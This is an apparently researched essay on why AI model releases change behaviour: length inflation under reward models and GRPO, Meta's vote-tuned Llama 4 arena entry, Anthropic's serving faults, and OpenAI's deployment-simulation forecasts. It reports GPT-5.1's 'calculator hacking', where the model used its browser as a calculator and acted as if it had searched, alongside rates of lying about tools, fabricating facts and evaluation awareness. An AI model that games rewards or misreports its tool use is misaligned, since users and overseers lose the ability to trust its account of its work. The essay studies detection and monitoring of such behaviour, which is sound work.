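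More recent reward models can still have this effect. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO against a 2025 reward model, using prompts from Chatbot Arena. They then repeated the training with a reward that shrinks as an answer gets longer:

$$r_i' = \frac{r_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

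| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before RL | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain reward | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, length-scaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before RL | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain reward | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, length-scaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

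Answers to the Arena-Hard prompts doubled in length with the plain reward. The models trained with the scaled reward scored as well or better with answers close to the original length, so most of the extra text was unnecessary. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell with the plain reward, although its answers to those prompts were 2.7 times as long.

If a developer corrects for length by subtracting a penalty instead, a model can raise its reward by writing very short answers, however bad they are. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty hurt performance at every strength they tried. Under their formula, shortening a worthless answer doesn't raise its score. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, an answer twice the average length needs a reward about 25% higher than an average-length answer's to get the same score.

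Current reward models differ in whether they favor longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on grade-school mathematics, using concise and padded versions of correct answers. An older model preferred the padded versions, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and penalized them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A developer that replaces its reward model could therefore unintentionally make the next release's answers longer or shorter.

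A developer can check for this mechanism by scoring concise and padded versions of the same answers with the reward model it used in training. If the padded versions score higher on average, the reward model favors length itself, not just the extra content that long answers often have. The covariance formula from the GPT-4o case, with length in place of sycophancy, then gives a rough estimate of the effect. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 300 tokens in length and 1 point in reward, and the correlation between the two is 0.3, average length initially grows by 90 tokens per unit of training pressure. To find out why a release writes longer answers, the developer would compare this figure for the old and new reward models, then retrain with a length-corrected reward.

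### Dividing by length in GRPO

RL can lengthen answers even if no reward favors length. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer, and its original formula then divides the answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens. The weight on each token is therefore

$$\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}$$

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000. Training therefore makes the short wrong answer less likely much faster than the long one, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, dividing by length favors short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO therefore tends toward shorter outputs when it trains only on correct answers, and longer ones when it trains only on wrong answers.

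This does not necessarily raise average length. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the push toward short correct answers and the push toward long wrong ones have the same total weight. Average length will probably rise if wrong answers vary more in length than correct ones. They plausibly do, since a model that can't solve a problem may either stop early or continue until it reaches the length limit.

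Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division partly explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer, which many people had taken as a sign of increasingly advanced reasoning. They proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. The only reward was 1 point for a correct final answer.

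At first, answers grew longer along with the reward under both algorithms, so the division cannot fully explain the growth. When the reward later began improving more slowly, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter on five benchmarks without reducing accuracy. A comparison using a small Llama model gave a similar result.

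Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves, which could also affect answer length. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of removing the length term, though removing it should shorten wrong answers, as it did here.

A developer can introduce this bias without meaning to. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source projects that use PPO, an older RL algorithm. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but the code in all five projects did. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. This leaves some doubt about the Qwen3 chat results too. The training formula that Li and colleagues give does not divide by length, but the code may have done so.

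If the division is the cause, wrong answers to the same problem should grow longer from checkpoint to checkpoint while correct ones do not, and the growth should continue after the reward levels off. A reward model that scores longer answers higher would tend to lengthen correct and wrong answers alike. The comparison has to use the same problem because hard problems produce both more errors and more text. Outsiders can check whether only the wrong answers grew longer by giving two successive releases mathematics problems with known answers. The developer could settle whether the division is responsible by retraining with a constant in place of $\ell_i$ and changing nothing else.

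### Tuning for public votes: Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, the platform behind the Chatbot Arena votes. That score put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison at first assumed in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the entry was the released model, then added a correction.

After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head comparisons. The entry's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, The Decoder reported. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The platform changed its rules and added the released version. By April 11 that version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech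 Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta replied that it was testing different versions and that the entry was one optimized for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The rules did not expressly forbid customized models, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But readers were not told that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

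This case differs from an unintended preference for length, because Meta deliberately tuned a model to please voters. That tuning is enough to explain why the variant was different, without invoking chance. Length may not have won the votes, though, since the variant's formatting and tone differed too. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work showing that controlling for length substantially reorders the rankings in crowdsourced votes, which suggests that length matters to these voters.

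Anyone with enough of the votes could estimate the contribution of length. A simple model for a comparison between answers from models $A$ and $B$ is

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

where $\theta$ is a model's strength at equal length and $\gamma$ is the advantage that voters give to each extra token. If the Llama variant's lead over the released version mostly vanished once the model included $\gamma$, length would explain most of it. Similar terms could test formatting and emoticons.

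Investigators would need the developer's records to identify this mechanism in an ordinary release. They would check whether the developer used a reward or training set based on public votes, or chose among several candidates by their arena scores. Choosing the highest scorer can lead to longer answers even if training never rewards length, just as A/B tests may have favored a flattering version of GPT-4o. Investigators could also compare the release with a model tuned from the same base without the votes. In Meta's case, the released Maverick partly serves this purpose, but the company has not said how else the two versions differed.

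### Useful reasoning and padding

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) proposes a standard for the length of answers to simple questions. For each prompt, it supplies the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user, and counts anything beyond that length as excess. This works when people agree that a short answer is best, but not for a difficult proof or a complicated medical question, where nobody knows the minimum length in advance.

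For HealthBench, OpenAI used a statistical correction instead. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, so the company ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much length alone raises the score. It estimated an increase of 2.99 points per 500 characters. It now subtracts points at that rate for text beyond 2,000 characters and adds a corresponding bonus for shorter answers.

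By this measure, the extra text in GPT-5.5 Instant was more than padding. Its answers were 198 characters longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's, which should have raised its score by about 1.2 points, but the score rose by 3.0. GPT-5.1 gained only 1.1 points over GPT-5, although its answers were 1,318 characters longer and the expected gain was 7.9. Of the five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score and the lowest corrected score. GPT-5.6 Sol gave shorter answers than GPT-5.5 and had a lower raw score but a slightly higher corrected one.

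Reasoning text has a more direct test, which is to limit its length and see whether accuracy falls. Li and colleagues compared four ways of training a small reasoning model:

| Training | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
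| Length-scaled reward | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

On the easier MATH500 problems, the strictest limit removed three quarters of the text and lowered the score by less than a point. On the competition problems, it lowered the score by 8.5 points, so a lot of the reasoning on those problems was useful. But the length-scaled reward cut a third of the text on the competition problems without lowering the score, so a single chain of thought can contain both useful steps and padding. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls some padding of this kind "stalling tokens".

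DeepSeek's longer reasoning looks more useful. From R1 to R1-0528, token use rose 92% and accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5%. But DeepSeek said the update used more computing power and better algorithms in post-training, so the newer model might also have been more accurate at the old length. Limiting it to 12,000 tokens would give a first indication, though a sudden limit, like the block on English tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview, could itself lower accuracy.

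### Would GPT-5.1 have been as long in another run?

OpenAI has not explained the length of GPT-5.1's answers. A reward for covering many rubric points, which would be another form of preference for length, might produce the high raw score and small gain per character. The figures do not separate right answers from wrong ones, so they can't confirm or rule out an effect of dividing by length. A different default verbosity setting might also explain the length, and the change in GPT-5.4's figures between March and April is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

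On the same test, GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 2,208 characters and GPT-5.2 Instant 2,145, only 3% less. If both GPT-5.1 models had been trained with the same reward model, one that scored longer answers higher, both should have written unusually long answers. The cause was therefore probably specific to the other GPT-5.1 model, perhaps one of its rewards, its settings or its training run.

If the cause was a reward that favored length, a run with another seed would probably have produced long answers too. In the Qwen3 experiment, answers to the Arena-Hard prompts became 2.1 times as long in the smaller model and 2.0 times as long in the larger one. Each size had only one run, but two such similar increases from different starting models are unlikely to be due to chance. Nobody has published a comparable test for GPT-5.1, so the length of its answers could have been peculiar to one run.

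## A training bug that rewarded sham web searches in GPT-5.1, and forecasts made before release

GPT-5.1 Thinking sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. In December 2025, OpenAI traced this behavior, which it named "calculator hacking", to a training bug that rewarded superficial tool use, and said that calculator hacking made up most of the model's deceptive behavior at deployment.

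OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies the habit as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that a real search would have required the model to cite sources.

Published deception rates fit the claim that one habit accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deception. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. On ChatGPT traffic, the rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and GPT-5's rate was slightly above GPT-5.2's, so about six of GPT-5.1's 7.7 percentage points were peculiar to that release. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on two other tests of deception. When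 OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 54% of the time, compared with 34.1% for GPT-5.1, and it was also more deceptive in a coding test.

### A fault in how the reward was computed

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o and the Nerdy reward worked as designed, and the trouble lay in what the designs favored. With a bug, the score that reaches the model differs from the one the developer meant to give. OpenAI's 2026 papers do not describe the faulty code, but a simple form would be

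$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i + b\,s_i$$

where $r_i$ is the intended reward for answer $i$, $s_i$ is 1 if the answer contains a superficial search and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the unintended bonus.

Suppose the model answers an arithmetic question eight times, always correctly, and two of the answers include a sham search. Under the intended reward all eight score the same, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. If each sham search earns a bonus of just 0.01, those two answers get an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. A bonus of 0.5 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The smaller bonus raises the group's average reward by only 0.0025, too little to notice on a training curve. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI may use another algorithm. Still, easy sums are a likely place for such a habit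 to start, because the intended reward doesn't favor one correct answer over another.

A developer can identify a bug by correcting the code and scoring the saved answers again. If sham searches no longer score higher, the code was at fault. This test wouldn't detect a badly chosen reward, because the code would already compute what the developer intended. A bug is also easier to fix than a badly chosen reward. OpenAI could reduce the weight on user approval only by giving up some approval, but fixing a bug involves no such tradeoff.

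Although a bug is unintended, it counts as part of the training pipeline rather than as variation between seeds, because every run executes the same code. Another run of GPT-5.1 with the same bug would probably have learned some form of sham tool use. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a loophole in a grader led to the same exploit under all three seeds. It is less certain which form the sham tool use would have taken, since a bonus for superficial tool use might reward a pointless query as much as a calculation. A bug that appears only occasionally, such as when a grading server is overloaded, would behave more like chance.

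### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method that OpenAI now uses to look for such habits before a launch.

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a user's message, so that everything up to that message remains.
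2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of ChatGPT.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the AI grader, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model. Check whether the audit missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

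The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All were with Thinking models and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, the developer interface, Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

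For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, 11 of which were disallowed content, such as hate or graphic violence. The other nine included calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming to work in the background. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, could read the chain of thought when it judged these nine, which matters because a user may be unable to tell a sham search from a real one.

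Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and change its behavior. GPT-5.2, when shown complete transcripts, classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

### How the forecasts compared with simpler methods

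One alternative was OpenAI's standard set of difficult test prompts, which were drawn from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved and cover only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the test prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those without test prompts, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

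Simulation's advantage over the test prompts is real but rests on few cases. The two methods gave different predictions in five of the 13, and simulation was right each time, which would happen by luck once in 32 tries if neither method were better. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the test prompts had become too easy to detect a difference. No model gave an unsafe answer to them, so they predicted no change. Nine of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI made the "forecasts" for those models after the fact.

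The other alternative was to assume that every rate would stay where it had been in the previous release. Williams and colleagues scored both forecasts with a standard measure of loss. For an observed rate $q$ and a forecast $p$, the loss per turn is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is smallest, on average, when the forecast equals the true rate, and it rises steeply when the forecast is far too low. For GPT-5.4, simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than the naive forecast's. A one-sided test found no evidence that simulation was better (p = 0.66).

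Simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where they changed less. OpenAI emphasizes the first figure on the grounds that large changes matter most. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. Selecting the large changes also selects the cases where the naive forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5, which favors simulation.

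The study's correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, has a similar weakness. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every release, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the observed rates. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the simulation forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, and using the previous release's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

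The table gives some of those rates per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

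The method worked best for lying about tools, where the forecast almost exactly matched a threefold rise. A developer who relied on the previous rate would have had no warning of that increase.

OpenAI made only some of these forecasts before release. It registered a first set in early March 2026, then improved the simulator after the launch and registered a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors, one in the test-prompt estimates and one in the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts. The p-value for beating the test prompts was 0.13 for the first set, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the corrections. The forecasts made before the launch therefore gave only weak evidence of an advantage, and Williams and colleagues write that the final result should not count as confirmation.

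### The missed rise in calculator hacking

The largest error was for calculator hacking itself. Simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. Without this category, the average losses of simulation and the naive forecast would have been nearly equal.

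Sampling error can't explain a gap of this size. In 200,000 replies, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases and the forecast rate about three. To find the reason, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ continues conversations taken from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the rate in real use. The total error then splits into two factors:

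$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

The first factor measures how unrealistic the simulator is by comparing real use with a simulation of the same model on the same kind of conversation. The second measures the effect of using older conversations. With a perfectly realistic simulator, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulator must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking.

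Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed. An obvious candidate for this kind of error is a habit that depends on the browser tool, which can appear only if the tool is available and responds normally. However, the simulator did not fail on every habit involving tools, because its forecast for lying about them was accurate.

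Tools are harder to simulate when their results depend on files or websites that change. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, it had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge shown one real and one simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with a newer model as the judge, the figure was 42%.

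The March system card used an early version of the forecasts. OpenAI concluded from them that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misaligned behavior, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking increased, but only to about one turn in 2,800, and it is one of the less harmful behaviors on the list.

### Why the habit outlasted GPT-5.1

According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study. Its rate must therefore have exceeded the 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4 and fallen by a factor of about 30 or more in GPT-5.2. One would expect a drop that large if OpenAI had fixed the bug.

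The habit persisted, though, and the bug alone cannot explain how common it was in later releases unless OpenAI had only partly fixed the bug. GPT-5.2 may have learned some sham searches from answers that GPT-5.1 wrote, as GPT-5.5 seems to have learned creature words from its predecessors. GPT-5.2 may also have started from weights that the faulty reward had already shaped. Either could explain why the habit outlasted a fix, but neither readily explains why it became more common again in GPT-5.4. Something new in training would have had to encourage it, perhaps another reward that favored visible tool use.

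The rise could also come partly from changes in how people used the model. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases. System prompts also changed during this time. The GPT-5.2 figure covers December and January, while the GPT-5.4 figure covers two weeks in March, so a different mix of questions may have given the newer model more opportunities for the behavior. OpenAI could check this by running both models on the same conversations in its improved simulator.

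For GPT-5.1, at least, calculator hacking was a property of the trained model and did not depend on what users asked in late 2025. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had the model continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. It showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in deployment, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

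The same experiment shows that outsiders can look for such habits without private data, though less accurately. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT conversations. They were least accurate for the categories most connected with tools and multi-step tasks. Calculator hacking is one of these, so the close match for GPT-5.1 may not hold for other models.

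Calculator hacking may have ended since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a simulation in which the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed none. This would have been weak evidence with the old simulator. If GPT-5.6 had GPT-5.4's rate and the simulator still found only one case in 21, a sample of 100,000 replies would contain no cases about 18% of the time. The newer simulator is better, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behavior, but some of its errors are still too large to be sampling noise. A count from real use would show whether the behavior has ended.

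### What a forecast can show about the cause

Deployment simulation measures the candidate model that the company is about to release. This is the right target for users, because a habit affects them the same way whether it came from the pipeline or from an unlucky run. In the notation of the first section, a forecast estimates the sum $\mu_j + d_j$, and simulating more replies cannot separate the two terms.

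To separate them, OpenAI would have to train the model again with other seeds and simulate each version. It could reuse the conversations and graders, so nearly all the extra cost would be in training. Simulating several checkpoints from the existing run would be cheaper. Engineers could then see when a habit appeared and compare that date with changes in the data or rewards, but they still wouldn't know how often other runs would develop the habit.

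For GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed how it calculates forecasts in a way that also helps to compare releases. It now divides one simulated rate by another:

$$\text{predicted change} = \frac{r(5.6 \to 5.5)}{r(5.5 \to 5.5)}$$

If the simulator halves the rate of some habit in both models, the error cancels when the two are compared. It doesn't cancel if the simulator affects one model more than the other, which is more likely when the new model uses its tools differently. Both models also answer the same conversations, so a change in what users ask can't explain a difference between them.

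OpenAI used this method to predict, among other changes, that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. It flagged changes at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, this would flag up to two on average. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulator since making them. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it had called the method experimental and warned of significant biases.

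OpenAI estimates that simulation can't detect habits rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. A reliable audit needs more than one case, and Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would always detect a new habit that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, a habit with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new habits at least that common, the audit would have at most a 5% chance of missing one or more of them. It found no such habits.

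The assumption that an audit will catch any behavior with ten cases is hard to test. Calculator hacking was the only new form of misalignment that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. OpenAI reports that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have caught it before launch, but it ran that audit after launch, and the behavior was unusually common.

The audits also looked only for misalignment. GPT-5.4 used "goblin" far more than its predecessors, but an audit for deception would be unlikely to flag a playful metaphor. OpenAI notes that simulation can be used to measure any property of a model's replies. Comparing word frequencies in old and new replies to the same messages could have revealed the increased use of "goblin", and a grader for sycophancy could have quantified some testers' concerns about GPT-4o.

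### Finding failures from users' reactions

Another OpenAI method starts from users' reactions to a model already in use. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models read past conversations and find those in which the user's mood got worse. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that could explain the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases. The models had no list of failures to look for.

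Some of these failures would be hard to write a test for in advance. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, and the user waited for hours before it admitted that it couldn't do the work. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue instead of continuing. One such offer is harmless, so a grader that checks replies one at a time would probably miss the pattern.

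Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. This makes them a good place to look for violations, but most violations could still be in other conversations. For example, if the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they account for only about 18% of the conversations with violations.

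The models' groupings matched known differences between releases. The models rated GPT-5 as less colloquial than GPT-4o, which fits complaints that it seemed colder, and GPT-5.1 as better than GPT-5 at following instructions. They also rated GPT-5.1 as more honest, although OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors had found GPT-5.1 Thinking far more deceptive than GPT-5. Sheahan does not specify which version of GPT-5.1 the models reviewed, but this method could easily miss a sham search, because the user has no reason to be annoyed if the calculation is correct.

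Mood is used here only to choose which conversations to inspect, and Sheahan states that it is not a training target. If OpenAI rewarded models for keeping users in a good mood, it would risk repeating the mistake it made with thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o.

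## Quirks caused by prompts and serving software rather than training

The quirks described so far came from training. An assistant can start behaving differently even while its weights stay the same, because every answer also depends on the system prompt, the settings, what the model's tools return, and the serving software, which runs the model on the developer's machines.

### How to check whether the weights are responsible

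The probability of an answer $y$ to a message $x$ can be written as

$$P(y \mid x, s, \theta, h)$$

where $s$ is the system prompt and settings, $\theta$ is the weights, and $h$ is the hardware and serving software. To find out which one caused a change in behavior, an engineer varies one and keeps the others fixed.

Running the same checkpoint with a different prompt, ideally the earlier one, tests $s$. Adding an instruction against the habit is less informative because it can also suppress a habit that came from training, as OpenAI's patch for creature words did in Codex. Running the same prompt on different hardware, or through another company's cloud service, tests $h$. If the habit appears on one type of chip but not on another, the weights alone cannot explain it.

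The timing of complaints is a third source of evidence. A serving fault begins and ends with changes to the software, and can get worse when traffic moves between servers. Engineers can compare the dates of complaints with their record of changes, though they need the rate of complaints over time, not just the earliest example.

These tests avoid the main difficulty with training quirks, which is separating the pipeline from chance. If the weights are the same before and after a change, both of those terms cancel, which leaves

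$$\hat{p}_{\text{after}} - \hat{p}_{\text{before}} = \Delta + (e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}})$$

where $\Delta$ is the effect of the change on this particular model and the $e$ terms are again sampling error. With enough answers from before and after the change, an engineer can measure $\Delta$ precisely without training anything.

### Three faults in serving Claude in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the company's serving systems.

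| Fault | Models | Active | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix began September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25–September 2 | Not published |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; rollbacks on September 4 and 12 | Not published |

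The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic sent many more ordinary requests to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. On Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, the share peaked at only 0.18%.

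A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach many users. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If a share $f$ of requests is misrouted independently, a user who makes $n$ requests has at least one misrouted with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. At the initial rate of 0.8%, 45 requests would give a 30% chance. In practice the errors clustered, because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the message before it. Some users therefore had long stretches of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

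The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration of Anthropic's servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai greeting or Chinese characters. This resembled DeepSeek-R1-Zero's language mixing, but the model had not learned it. Customers who used the models through other companies' platforms did not see the problem, and it stopped when Anthropic rolled back the configuration. A habit in the model's weights would have appeared on every platform and continued after the rollback.

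The token selection fault was harder to find. To choose the next token, the software picks at random from the most likely candidates, taking enough of them to cover a set share of the probability, such as 99%. Claude's probabilities were computed as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Numbers that differ in 32 bits, such as 0.4001 and 0.4005, can round to the same value in 16 bits. Because of this mismatch, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most likely, and the software dropped the most likely token altogether.

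Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which turned out to have been hiding a deeper bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and how many requests the chip was processing together. If the software drops a token with probability $p_1$, the probability of every other token $j$ becomes

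$$p_j' = \frac{p_j}{1-p_1}$$

When $p_1$ is 0.95, every alternative becomes 20 times as likely. A word the model would have written once in 1,000 times at that point now appears once in 50.

Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the bug on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The evidence for Opus 3 was user reports consistent with the bug. In a September 12 entry in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic listed Opus 3 as affected, but in the postmortem five days later it said only that the bug could have affected the model.

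Anthropic took weeks to find these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still passes an evaluation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the token selection bug could behave differently when they turned on debugging tools. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change it had made that day. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

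### Claude Code in 2026: a default setting, a bug and a prompt edit

In March 2026 Anthropic began investigating new complaints, this time mostly about Claude Code. Its April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | Type | Active | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default | Setting | March 4–April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
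| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Software fault | March 26–April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | Prompt edit | April 16–20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made medium effort the default because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, but most users kept the new default, and many found the tool less intelligent. Users could check whether the new default was the cause by setting the effort back to high.

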